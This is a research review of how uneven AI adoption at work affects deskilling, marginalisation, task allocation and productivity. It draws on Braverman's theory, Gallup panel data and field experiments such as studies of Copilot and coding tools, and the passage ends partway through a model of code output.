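# Uneven use of AI at work and its effects on workers' skills, status and careers

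## What do deskilling and marginalisation mean when only some workers use AI?

Large language models are programs that produce text and code in answer to written requests. They have become ordinary office tools since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but workers have taken them up at very different rates. One employee may use a model every day while another, with the same job title and the same manager, never uses one. This difference may affect what work each of them gets, which skills they keep, how colleagues see them, and their pay and prospects.

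Two contract administrators in the same office might work differently. One gives a language model her notes from each meeting, then corrects and sends the letter, summary and slides it drafts. The other writes all of these himself because he is good at it and likes to know exactly what they contain. Over a year, she may finish more letters than he does, or finish the same number and go home earlier. Their manager may start giving her the urgent jobs and him the delicate ones. When the tool is down, she may find that drafting from a blank page has become hard. Her colleague may find that fewer people care that he can draft without it. Others in the office may think she is quick, or think she is lazy. The employer may also ban the tool for confidential contracts or require everyone to use it.

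People fear that he may be passed over for avoiding AI, and that she may lose skill, or her colleagues' respect, by using it. They usually call these fears "marginalisation" and "deskilling", but use both words loosely.

Much of the research on AI at work tested chatbots that did far less than the tools available by late 2026. By then, workplace AI could search, summarise, draft and write code on request. AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a series of steps, could complete many tasks from start to finish with little human direction.

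### Braverman and the separation of planning from execution

Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire one, because a tool or a redesign of the job removes the practice it requires. The idea owes most to Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which argued that management uses technology and the organisation of work to separate planning a job from carrying it out.

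He starts from the idea that a wage buys some hours of a person's capacity to work, and that how much work gets done in those hours depends on who decides how to do the job. As long as the workers are the ones who know how to do it, they largely set the pace. Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management", understood this from his time as a foreman at the Midvale Steel Company, where he reckoned that the men under him had ten times his own knowledge and skill.

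Braverman retells Taylor's account of a gang at Bethlehem Steel who carried 92-pound pieces of iron up a plank into railway cars. Each man loaded about 12.5 tons a day. Taylor chose one labourer, whom he called Schmidt, raised his pay from $1.15 to $1.85 a day, and had a man with a watch tell him when to lift, walk and rest. Schmidt then loaded 47.5 tons a day, though Taylor admitted that only about one man in eight in the gang could have kept this up. Taylor introduced no new machine, but he took over the decisions about timing, which were the only decisions in the job.

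Skilled work took Taylor longer to study. By his count, a machinist at a lathe had to settle twelve variables, including the depth of the cut, the speed and the shape of the tool. Taylor spent twenty-six years running between 30,000 and 50,000 tests, then condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination for each step. His machinists then worked to instructions. Braverman drew three principles from this. Management gathers up the workers' knowledge, moves the thinking to a planning department, and uses its monopoly of that knowledge to control every step. Splitting a job into parts also saves wages, as Charles Babbage described in 1832, because the employer need not pay a skilled wage for the simple ones.

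Braverman saw work under capitalism polarising, with a few people planning and a great many carrying out the plans. Later readers often reduce the book to the claim that capitalism makes all work steadily simpler, but John Bellamy Foster notes in his introduction to the 1998 edition that Braverman never used the word "deskilling" and did not think the average level of skill in society was falling. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) makes the same correction. Braverman also did not think machines made this outcome inevitable. His example was pin-making, where a single modern machine had combined the steps that Adam Smith's workers once divided among themselves, and where the people around the machine could in principle have shared its design and repair.

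Still, critics find the argument too simple. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), a review of this tradition, summarises their objection that a new technology can create demand for new skills while breaking up or downgrading existing work, and that the effects differ by occupation, by experience and by how people use it. Foster replies that such cases modify a general tendency but do not refute it.

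Braverman's theory is also harder to apply when adoption is uneven. Taylor imposed his system on the whole shop, but a contract administrator who uses a chatbot has often chosen to, while her colleague has chosen not to. She hands the planning to software rather than to her manager, who may know no more about the job than before. The theory therefore covers only part of what people now mean by deskilling.

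### Lost skill, unlearned skill and lost control

The most familiar meaning of deskilling is the loss of a skill through reliance on a tool. In *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, Crowston and Bolici recount a case that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues published in 2023, before most firms had language models. A company's accountants had relied for years on a highly automated accounting package. Their loss of skill stayed hidden until the company replaced the package with a less automated one, when they could no longer carry out one of their own processes and the work was disrupted.

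Medical writers use the term "never-skilling" for a trainee's failure to develop a capability because the AI does the thinking that would have built it. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, the physicians Berzin and Topol introduced the term alongside "deskilling", which they reserved for the erosion of an ability someone already has, and "mis-skilling", which means learning bad habits from wrong AI output. Never-skilling is the hardest of the three to detect in an office, because a new administrator who uses a model can produce respectable letters in her first week, and there is no earlier, better version of her work to compare them with. The only fair comparison is with people who learned the job without the tool.

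The loss of control when someone else redesigns the job is closest to Braverman's idea of deskilling. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) describes this in freelance work, first among translators and more recently among software developers. Clients who used to order a translation now send a machine's version and ask the translator to correct it. The paper argues from these cases and does not measure anyone's skill before and after, but the mechanism is clear enough. Freelancers build their skills mainly through paid work, so when that work turns into checking, they lose the practice they got from translating or writing code themselves. Declining to use AI gives translators little protection, because they still depend on clients who order translations from scratch.

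All of these differ from skill obsolescence, in which a skill loses value even though the worker is as good at it as before. Cedefop's *Preventing skill obsolescence* (2012), a briefing from the European Union's agency for vocational training, distinguishes "physical" obsolescence, where abilities decline through age or disuse, from "economic" obsolescence, where a job needs them less or not at all. Physical obsolescence through disuse is the same as deskilling. The economic sense is the one that matters here.

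In a 2022 experiment that Crowston and Bolici describe, Campero and colleagues asked programmers to reproduce a web page, and those who used the language model GPT-3 finished about 30% faster. Then 50 people who were not programmers did the same task with the model, and 95% of them finished in about the time the professionals took. The researchers called this a form of deskilling, though the professionals had lost no skill. Instead, more people could now do their job, possibly for less money. A rough test for telling lost skill from obsolete skill is to see how well a worker does without the tool. If she does worse than she used to, she has lost skill; if she does as well as ever but nobody will pay the old price for her work, her skill has become obsolete.

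AI does not always make expertise less valuable. In a study of 40 telephone sales agents by Jia and colleagues (2024), an AI system made the first calls and passed on the promising customers, and the best human agents were then 2.8 times as likely as the worst to make a sale. Crowston and Bolici suspect that tools with ready-made prompts and easily checked output tend to narrow the gaps between workers, while tools that leave a lot of judging and editing to the user favour experts. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) includes both effects in a model of wages, in which better AI raises the return to some experience, because judgement complements the tool, and lowers the return to experience with pre-AI routines. The net effect can be positive early in a career and negative later, though the model does not treat all senior experience as obsolete.

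So the same chatbot can cause one administrator to lose her skill and make the other's skill worth less, even if he keeps it.

### Marginalisation as something an outsider could check

Marginalisation is a loss of influence, good assignments or prospects inside an organisation, whether or not the worker also loses the job. Feeling sidelined is common and hard to interpret, so it helps to use the term for losses that show up in assignments, ratings, promotions or dismissals.

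In survey data, it is easy to confuse what workers fear with what has happened to them. Cedefop's 2011 pilot survey found that about 30% of German workers who thought their skills were out of date, or becoming so, feared losing their jobs, compared with about 20% of those who thought their skills were up to date. These figures measure fear and do not establish that employers treated anyone differently.

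Dismissal is the clearest sign of marginalisation, but it comes late and its cause can be unclear. Revell (2026), in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*, reports Gallup polling data showing that 62% of laid-off workers were non-users of AI. Only 1% of those laid off gave AI or automation as the main reason. About half of all US employees hardly use AI, so non-users do look over-represented, but the figures don't show whether employers let them go for avoiding AI or because they worked in roles and companies that were cutting staff. Work assignments probably change much earlier, and this connects marginalisation with deskilling, because a person who stops getting the hard cases also stops practising on them.

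All of this can also apply to people who use AI. A manager who distrusts work written with a chatbot's help may mark down a frequent user, who can lose influence as a result, just as a colleague who avoids AI can lose it by seeming behind the times.

### Declining AI and not having it

Most surveys record how often people use AI, but their cutoffs differ. Gallup counts people who use AI at work at least a few times a week as frequent users, and treats use once a year or less as non-use. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) counts anyone who uses AI for work at least monthly as a user. Someone who uses a chatbot for work twice a month would therefore be a user under that definition, but Gallup would class them as an "infrequent" user.

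A bigger difficulty is that non-use has several causes. Workers may not want to use AI, they may lack the tool or the training, or their employer may forbid it. These cases can look the same in the data, so a worker whose employer blocks AI could be mistaken for one who resists it.

Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026. Among non-users whose organisations provide AI, 46% preferred to keep working the way they do now, 43% had ethical objections and 39% did not believe AI could help with their work (Kemp, *AI in the Workplace*). *‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026), on the same poll, adds that about a quarter had tried AI at work and found it unhelpful, and about two in ten did not feel prepared to use it well. When organisations provide AI, then, employees who don't use it mostly decline it for their own reasons.

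That finding leaves out everyone whose employer provides nothing. In August 2026 only 49% of US employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI. *Workers Grow More Uneasy About AI as Employer Support Declines*, in The National CIO Review, describes a late-2025 survey by the non-profit Jobs for the Future in which 36% of workers said they had the training and resources they needed to use AI, down from 45% a year earlier. The figures show less clearly how permission affects use. Kemp reports that 68% of employees who strongly agree that their organisation has clear AI policies are frequent users, against 47% of the rest. This fits the idea that unclear rules keep people from using AI, but organisations that write clear policies may also be keener on AI in general.

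One person can also have several reasons for not using AI. In *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US adults, not only workers, 83% of those who never use chatbots gave lack of interest as a reason and 55% gave not knowing how, so many must have given both. Some people use AI for certain tasks and refuse it for others. Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland whom O'Brien and Sanders interviewed, uses AI weekly for mundane tasks but makes her own PowerPoint slides because "it took me time to hone up my skill". A survey of how often people use AI would count her as a user and not record her refusal to use it for slides.

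### Comparing users with non-users

If a survey found that AI users earn more than non-users, AI might not be the cause, because the two groups may have differed before either used it. A gap that comes from who chooses a tool, or who is given it, is a selection effect. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that US employees who use AI are more likely to hold good-quality jobs already, so some of the apparent benefits of AI may come from the jobs themselves.

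Where researchers can follow people over time, they often use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Imagine a firm that gives an AI tool to its northern office and not to its southern one. Before the change the northern office handles 40 contracts a week and the southern office 36. Six months later the figures are 52 and 42. Comparing the offices at the end gives a gap of 10, which ignores the northern office's head start. Looking at the northern office alone gives a gain of 12, which ignores whatever made the southern office busier too. The method subtracts one change from the other:

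(52 − 40) − (42 − 36) = 6 contracts a week.

The estimate that the tool added 6 contracts is correct only if the number of contracts at the two offices would have changed by the same amount without it. If the firm chose the northern office for the tool because it expected a busy spring there, the estimate is too high.

Comparing AI users with non-users is harder when they work in the same office, because the tool can change the non-users' work too. Suppose the users clear routine contracts so fast that the manager gives them some of the non-users' contracts. The users go from 40 contracts to 52, and the non-users fall from 36 to 30. Subtracting the non-users' change from the users' change gives 18, although the office as a whole handles only 6 more contracts than before. Researchers measuring productivity would want to remove the effect of this transfer, while those studying marginalisation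 would look for the six contracts that the non-users lost.

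## Who uses AI at work, who does not, and why?

In August 2026, 32% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a week, including 16% who used it every day, according to Gallup's running tracker, *Artificial Intelligence*. Another 47% used it once a year or less. This split depends partly on the kind of work people do. Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance, but 17% or less in seven of the ten industries Gallup tracks.

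The type of work does not fully explain who uses AI, because people in the same job also differ in whether they use it. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used a national US survey to measure, task by task, who uses generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). In most occupations, and for most tasks, fewer than half of workers used it.

### How occasional users became frequent ones

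In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) followed 33,743 US workers through Gallup's Workforce Panel from 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Gallup surveys many of the same people repeatedly, so he could track how individuals' use of AI changed. He kept Gallup's cutoffs for frequent users and non-users, and classed those who used AI a few times a month or a year as occasional users. Gallup defined AI for respondents as a computer doing or enhancing a task that a person normally does, so the answers cover more than chatbots.

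The share of frequent users rose from 9.7% in 2023 to 12.1% in 2024 and 27.4% in early 2026. Occasional use doubled to about 20% by the middle of 2025 and then stayed there. Makridis concludes that growth since 2024 came mostly from occasional users turning into frequent ones. Over the whole period, 28% of occasional users became frequent users by the next time Gallup asked them, compared with 8% of non-users.

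However, non-users are a much larger group than occasional users. In early 2026 about 52 of every 100 workers were non-users and 21 were occasional users. At Makridis's average rates, about six of those 100 would move from occasional to frequent use between one survey and the next, and about four (8% of non-users) would go straight from non-use to frequent use. About 23% of frequent users had cut back or stopped by the next survey, and 43% of the workers Gallup surveyed more than once changed category at least once. Many of the people a study labels "non-users" will therefore be users a year later.

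### Rank and income

In 2023, 16% of senior leaders and 8% of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) used AI frequently. By the end of 2025, both shares had more than doubled, to the low 40s and low 20s, and the gap had grown from 8 percentage points to about 20.

Frequent use has also diverged by income, mostly because it grew so much at the top. In 2023 it was between 8% and 11% in most household income brackets. By early 2026 it had reached nearly 46% in households earning $180,000 or more, compared with about 20% in those earning between $48,000 and $90,000 and about 19% in those earning less. These are household incomes, so a badly paid worker with a well-paid spouse counts as high-income.

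Unequal access to the tools seems to explain little of why senior people use AI more. Kemp finds that, in organisations that make AI available, 67% of leaders were frequent users in February 2026, against 52% of managers and 46% of individual contributors. The 21-point gap between leaders and individual contributors is about the same as in the whole workforce. Kemp attributes it largely to the work itself, since leaders and managers more often sit at desks and spend their time writing, planning and analysing.

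### Why junior staff can still be the heaviest users

OpenAI's records seem to contradict this. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) counted the messages that employees of 1,764 organisations sent on ChatGPT Enterprise, the version companies buy for their staff, six months after each organisation adopted it. Early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same firm, while managers, directors and executives sent fewer than average.

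The two studies measure different things. Gallup asks all kinds of employees how often they use AI. OpenAI's researchers compared only people who had used ChatGPT that week. They did not know how many employees each firm had at each level, so they could not calculate what share of trainees or managers used it. Every firm in their sample had also already bought the tool, but this matters less because Kemp found leaders well ahead in AI use even where everyone's employer provides it.

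In a hypothetical firm with ten trainees and ten managers, four trainees use ChatGPT and send 25 messages a week each, while seven managers use it and send 12 each. A survey would correctly show that managers are more likely to use ChatGPT (70% against 40%), while message logs would correctly show that the trainees who use it send more messages (25 a week against 12).

Message counts are also a rough measure of reliance on AI. A director may ask for one long market summary, while a trainee sends 15 short questions about a spreadsheet formula. Chatterji and colleagues warn that message volume does not fully measure economic importance. In the average firm, early-career workers made up only about 7% of weekly active users, compared with 24% for managers and directors, although many active users had no usable job title in the data. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that junior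 employees who use ChatGPT at work tend to use it a lot.

It does agree with Makridis that existing users are doing more with AI. Among firms that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025, the amount of text the system produced grew about fourfold by March 2026.

### What senior and junior employees write about AI

Keum and Wang (2026), in *Positional Technology*, tried to separate rank from other differences between workers. They analysed 12 million reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees anonymously list their employers' pros and cons. They searched the reviews for 34 AI-related terms and used job titles and career data to place each reviewer on one of seven levels, from entry-level to senior executive.

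The researchers' strictest comparison is between people in the same firm, year and occupation, such as a senior and a junior lawyer at one firm. This rules out the possibility that senior employees mention AI more only because they work for firms keener on AI or in occupations more affected by it. Senior employees still mentioned AI more. Before the researchers accounted for the firm, each step up in rank went with 45% to 116% more mentions than the average, depending on the model. Within a single firm, the difference was about half as large.

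The link between rank and mentions of AI was more than twice as strong in the "pros" as in the "cons". Senior reviewers connected AI with business strategy and productivity, while junior ones connected it with their skills, careers and workplace culture. Keum and Wang explain this partly with an argument close to Braverman's, that senior people decide whether and how to adopt a technology and can apply it to other people's jobs, while junior staff have to live with the decision.

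Keum and Wang say that they measure how much AI stands out in people's working lives, so their evidence is better read as a record of who welcomes AI than of who uses it. An executive who never opens a chatbot may praise the company's AI strategy in a review, and an analyst who uses one all day may find it too ordinary to mention. Even in 2026, only 0.91% of reviews mentioned AI. People also choose whether to post a review, although the researchers found no shift in the seniority of reviewers between 2020 and 2026.

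### Employers with a clear AI strategy

Gallup also asked employees whether their organisation had communicated a clear plan for using AI. By August 2026 only 26% said yes. In Makridis's data, workers who said yes were about 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users, after he adjusted for demographics and for how they rated their workplace. This difference was much larger than the difference for any other workplace factor he tested.

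Publishing a plan would not necessarily raise a company's AI use by 27 points. People who use AI every day are probably more likely to notice or remember a plan. The main estimate also does not adjust for occupation, and software firms are more likely than restaurants to have both a strategy and many AI users. Makridis suspects that employees judge whether a "strategy" exists from their daily dealings with managers, because those who had received meaningful feedback in the past week were more likely to report one. Kemp's figures are consistent with this. Where AI was available, 78% of employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported its use were frequent users, compared with 44% of the rest.

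Makridis then looked at how AI users feel about their jobs, measuring differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers spread. A difference of 0.1 is small. Frequent users without a clear strategy reported 0.115 standard deviations more burnout than people who hardly used AI, and about the same engagement, meaning how involved and supported they felt at work. Where there was a clear strategy, most of the extra burnout disappeared and frequent users were about 0.2 standard deviations more engaged than non-users.

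The results weaken in comparisons of the same worker over time, which remove lasting differences between people. A clear strategy still went with higher engagement among frequent users, but the extra gain shrank from 0.213 to 0.064. The apparent protection against burnout vanished, which suggests that less burnt-out people tend to work in organisations with clear plans, and that the plans may have done little to prevent burnout. Among workers who changed employers, the protection reappeared and was large, but this group is small and people don't change jobs at random. The engagement result is more reliable than the burnout result, but it is modest.

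### Europe in 2024

The widest European evidence is older and comes from *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026), which is based on face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries. Most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024. Interviewers asked workers whether their job involved using AI that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations, and gave ChatGPT as an example. Overall, 12% said yes, and the national figures ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

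These levels are now out of date. Henseke cites US surveys in which the share of workers using generative AI on the job rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026, and European use has grown as well. His account of who starts first goes out of date more slowly. He ranked occupations by how much language models could speed up their tasks, and use ranged from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth to almost 25% in the most exposed fifth.

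Even in the most exposed fifth, three-quarters of workers were not using AI. Henseke compared people in the same occupation and found that university graduates were more likely to use AI when their jobs were exposed to it, as were people whose jobs involved solving problems and making difficult decisions. So were employees with a say in how their organisation runs, for instance because managers consult them before setting objectives. Workplace size made no clear difference once he took these things into account. The link with influence fits the American pattern, where use rises with rank, though here it also holds for people who manage nobody.

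The link between exposure to AI and use of it was much stronger in countries where more people work at computers. Among countries with similar levels of computer use, the link was stronger in those that trained more of their workers, and national productivity made almost no difference. In Denmark, workers were much more likely to use chatbots when their employers encouraged it.

Henseke found that AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than comparable non-users to say that technology had removed some of their tasks. But when he used a design meant to separate the effect of AI from changes already under way in those jobs, he detected no effect. People whose jobs were changing anyway seem to have been more likely to take up AI.

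### Gender, age and education

Men used AI at work more than women in most of the 35 countries. Overall, 13.8% of men used it, compared with 9.7% of women. When Henseke compared men and women with the same education and seniority, the gap widened from 4.3 to 5.6 points, because women's qualifications should have made them more likely to use AI. The gap was concentrated in the fifth of occupations where AI could do the most. There, men were 7.5 points ahead of women in the same occupation, while the gap in the other four-fifths was too small to be certain of.

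*Who Uses AI (and How)?*, Imas's review of research up to February 2026, describes a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard in which women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work. The gap may be so large because the study covered only highly exposed occupations. The review also describes an experiment with 595 business students in Norway, in which women were more likely to see using AI as cheating and to give up when it failed on the first try. The gender gap disappeared after accounting for these attitudes. Students are not employees, but the finding suggests that women are not simply less able to use the tools.

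The gender gap in AI use at work has probably narrowed, but it has not closed. In Makridis's panel, men are only 2 to 3 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar women to be frequent users, and Henseke cites international data from late 2025 that show a much smaller gap than his own data do. In a survey of 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026, Lazer and colleagues still found men more likely than women to say that AI saved them time at work.

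Age makes only a small difference. In Makridis's data, each extra year of age lowers the chance of frequent use by about 0.2 percentage points, so a 55-year-old would be about 4 points less likely to use AI frequently than a similar 35-year-old. A linear estimate like this can miss a peak in the middle of the age range. Lazer and colleagues found that workers aged 25 to 44 were more likely to report saving time than older or younger workers.

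Education makes a larger difference. Makridis found that graduates were 9 to 16 percentage points more likely to be frequent users, depending on which other factors he controlled for. *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of American workers by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and the polling company Ipsos, reports that 80% of college graduates use AI at work at least occasionally, while half of workers who earn under $50,000 and have no degree never do. Among white-collar workers, 54% used it at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers. Differences by race do not follow the same pattern as those by income and education. White workers in Makridis's panel were 3 to 4 percentage points less likely than others to be frequent users.

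Workers who choose to take up AI tend to be ahead already. The Danish workers who adopted ChatGPT, for example, had been earning more than their colleagues before it existed. Experiments that hand out AI at random often find that it helps weaker workers most, but Imas points out that the experimenters usually provide the tool, a suitable task and some training. AI may therefore not narrow these gaps when workers decide for themselves whether to use it.

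### Reasons for not using AI

Kemp compares the reasons that non-users gave in Gallup's February 2026 poll with those of infrequent users, again only among workers whose employer provides AI. People could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Worry about data privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
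| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Do not believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Habit and privacy concerns are common among both users and non-users of AI, so they seem to limit how much people use it as well as whether they use it at all. Ethical objections and doubts about AI's usefulness separate the two groups much more clearly. People who think AI is wrong, or irrelevant to their job, are unlikely to try it.

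Working without AI out of habit can be sensible. A worker who already writes good letters gains little from learning to prompt a chatbot to write them, and may lose time at first. The habit can also be a matter of identity. Imas cites an experiment in which Italian jobseekers often cared more about whether a new skill fitted their sense of who they were than about what it would pay. The experiment was not about AI, but it may help explain why people who are proud of doing the work themselves don't use it.

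Learning to use AI takes time, which employers often don't provide. When Microsoft introduced its Copilot assistant in one of its own divisions, use jumped and then collapsed, which the company attributed to employees having no protected time to learn it. Even software engineers, who work with the most developed AI tools, can be slow to start. Imas describes a study of 100,000 engineers at 500 firms in which only about half had begun using AI coding tools 18 months after their employer bought them. In Denmark, non-users most often said that they needed training. Women were more likely than men to give this reason, while men more often cited employer restrictions.

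Some people try AI and decide that it isn't good enough. Bloch, a lawyer quoted in Fortune (2026), tested it for legal research and found that it made things up, even when she used tools built for lawyers. She worries that colleagues who were already careless with case law will submit false citations and face sanctions from judges. Her objection depends on her job, because an invented case in a court filing does far more harm than a clumsy phrase in a first draft, which takes a minute to fix.

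The effect of job-loss fear on AI use is less clear. *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026), an article on the Gallup data for the news site Semafor, lists fear of being replaced among the reasons employees gave for not using it. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of US workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 percentage points in a year.

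Workers who expect to be replaced use AI more. In Makridis's panel, those who thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years were 9 to 15 percentage points more likely to be frequent users. They may be learning the tool to protect themselves, or they may have become worried after seeing what it can do. They may also work in the occupations that AI affects most. Fear of replacement probably still keeps some individuals from using AI.

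Other motives are harder to count. Some workers avoid AI, or hide their use of it, because they expect colleagues to think less of them. The poll does not separate the many different ethical objections to AI, including religious ones.

### How much of non-use is refusal?

Kemp's percentages cover only people whose employers provide AI, and most non-users are not in that group. In polling from early 2026, about 50 of every 100 employees used AI once a year or less and, according to the news agency UNB's report of the poll, about 40 worked for organisations that had introduced it. At least 46% of people at every level in those organisations were frequent users, so at most 54% could have been non-users. That is roughly 22 of the 50 non-users.

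At most 22 of the 50 non-users, or 44%, had access to AI through their employer. The real share must be lower, because some of those 22 were infrequent users. If 43% of those 22 were ethically opposed, that is about nine people, or fewer than one in five non-users. The calculation uses rounded figures and assumes that organisations that had "introduced" AI are the same ones that "make it available".

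Refusal may be more common than this suggests, because anyone can open a chatbot on their own phone. Some of the other 28 or more non-users may also have ethical objections, and Kemp's figures don't cover them. But many of them work in jobs where a chatbot is of little use, and they may never have had to decide whether to refuse one. A study that counted every non-user as having rejected AI would be wrong about most of them.

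## How does uneven use change what each worker produces and which tasks they get?

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents while their employer, a large software company, introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant read an agent's chat with a customer and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. It raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average.

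Newer and weaker agents gained the most, about 30%. The best agents became slightly faster, but their conversations got slightly worse. With the assistant, agents two months into the job did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant spread the best agents' habits, which the model had picked up from past conversations, because weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones.

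The tool is old by now. The paper's first draft came out in April 2023, and the assistant, which ran on an OpenAI GPT model of the time, only suggested text. But *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, also found that service quality declined among the top performers.

### Narrower gaps among users, a wider gap with non-users

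Results like these suggest that AI makes workers more equal, but the comparison changes when only some workers use it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss, used several documents to work out what had gone wrong in a business, and wrote a reply proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers compared people who had completed more than half of a university or college course with people who had not.

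AI raised the scores of the less educated group by 1.24 standard deviations and those of the more educated group by 0.83. In the table, zero is the average score of less educated people without AI.

| Average score (standard deviations) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less education | 0 | 1.24 |
| More education | 0.55 | 1.38 |

When nobody had AI, more educated people scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than less educated people. When everybody had it, the gap was only 0.14, three-quarters smaller. But less educated people with AI scored 0.69 higher than more educated people without it, a bigger gap than education had produced. If only the more educated people used AI, as is more common in real workplaces, they would lead by 1.38, two and a half times their original advantage.

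The exercise probably overstates what a non-user would lose in an office, because it took only about 20 minutes and required no knowledge of a particular firm, so experience on the job didn't help. Most experiments share this weakness. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, found that over 70% of experimental studies used simple, well-defined tasks. Novices tended to gain most on those tasks, partly because some submitted the AI's text unchanged. Results on complex tasks were mixed.

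AI may also widen the gap between programmers. In a study published in *Science*, Daniotti and colleagues analysed more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, less experienced programmers used AI the most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. Cruces and colleagues also cite an experiment in Kenya in which AI business advice helped entrepreneurs who were already doing well and hurt those who were doing badly. Both results fit Crowston and Bolici's suspicion that tools favour experts when their output needs a lot of judging.

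### Time saved on email but not in meetings

A worker who saves time with AI does not necessarily produce more. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, but the random assignment makes it harder to bias the results in the tool's favor.

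Before the experiment, the average participant spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours. Among workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because of the experiment, it cut email time by 3.6 hours, or 31%. They replied to about as many email threads as before and gained almost four hours a week in email-free blocks of at least half an hour.

Workers used Copilot most in meetings, mainly for summaries and follow-up notes, but they spent about as long in meetings as before. They may have finished documents somewhat faster, but they did not take charge of more of them.

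Dillon and colleagues think coordination explains the difference. A worker can decide alone how to deal with her inbox, but she cannot shorten a meeting unless her colleagues agree. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Workers with more such colleagues showed the same pattern, but even in the half of the sample with the most, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot, so the experiment could not test what happens when a whole team has it.

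In a team where only some people use AI, a user's gains may therefore go unnoticed, because her manager sees the same number of documents and the same people in meetings. She may have spent the extra hours on better work, which the researchers could not have detected because they could not see what she wrote, or she may have gone home earlier. Either way, these early users did not visibly take work from their colleagues or receive more of it.

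### When more activity means more value

Software developers leave a more detailed record of their work than most office workers. They save changes to code in small bundles called commits. When the work is ready, they submit a pull request, which asks colleagues to check the changes and add them to the shared code. They also publish finished versions of the software, called releases.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Most used Cursor or Claude Code, AI tools that write and edit code. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

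AI probably did not cause all of this increase. A difference-in-differences comparison with colleagues in the same months showed a gain of about 1.5 times by the end of the period. The rest of the growth reached everyone at once in early 2026, and the data cannot show how much of it came from AI. Even the smaller figure depends on the method, as estimates of the average rise when a developer adopted AI ranged from about 14% to 42%.

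Gains also vary widely around the average. The heaviest quarter of users submitted about three times as many pull requests after adopting AI, while average users gained between 5% and 26% and light users gained nothing. Part of the gap between heavy and light users is a selection effect, because early adopters were already submitting far more than their colleagues before they used AI. Productive developers may use the tools more because they have more to do.

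The extra pull requests seem to have contained real work. The median length of a pull request rose from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply cut the same work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality.

However, the number of pull requests grew while the share reversed held steady, so reversals per developer rose about 1.4 times. Reversals also reveal only the mistakes that somebody notices, and the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% over the same period. He and colleagues warn that their measure misses defects and code that will be hard to maintain later.

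Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied how much of the extra activity led to released software. They combined records from GitHub, where many programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on AI tool use, covering more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. They matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately.

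Developers who had taken up every generation of tools, including AI agents, made 180% more commits and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. For example, a developer who would have made 100 commits and 10 releases without AI would make 280 commits and 13 releases with it. A colleague without AI would appear to do about a third as much work if their manager counted commits, but over three-quarters as much if the manager counted releases.

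Demirer and colleagues explain this with what economists call the weak-link hypothesis. Writing code is only one stage. People still have to decide what to build, check it and prepare it for release, and AI helps less with those stages. The researchers estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weight on code and human work, is:

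output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

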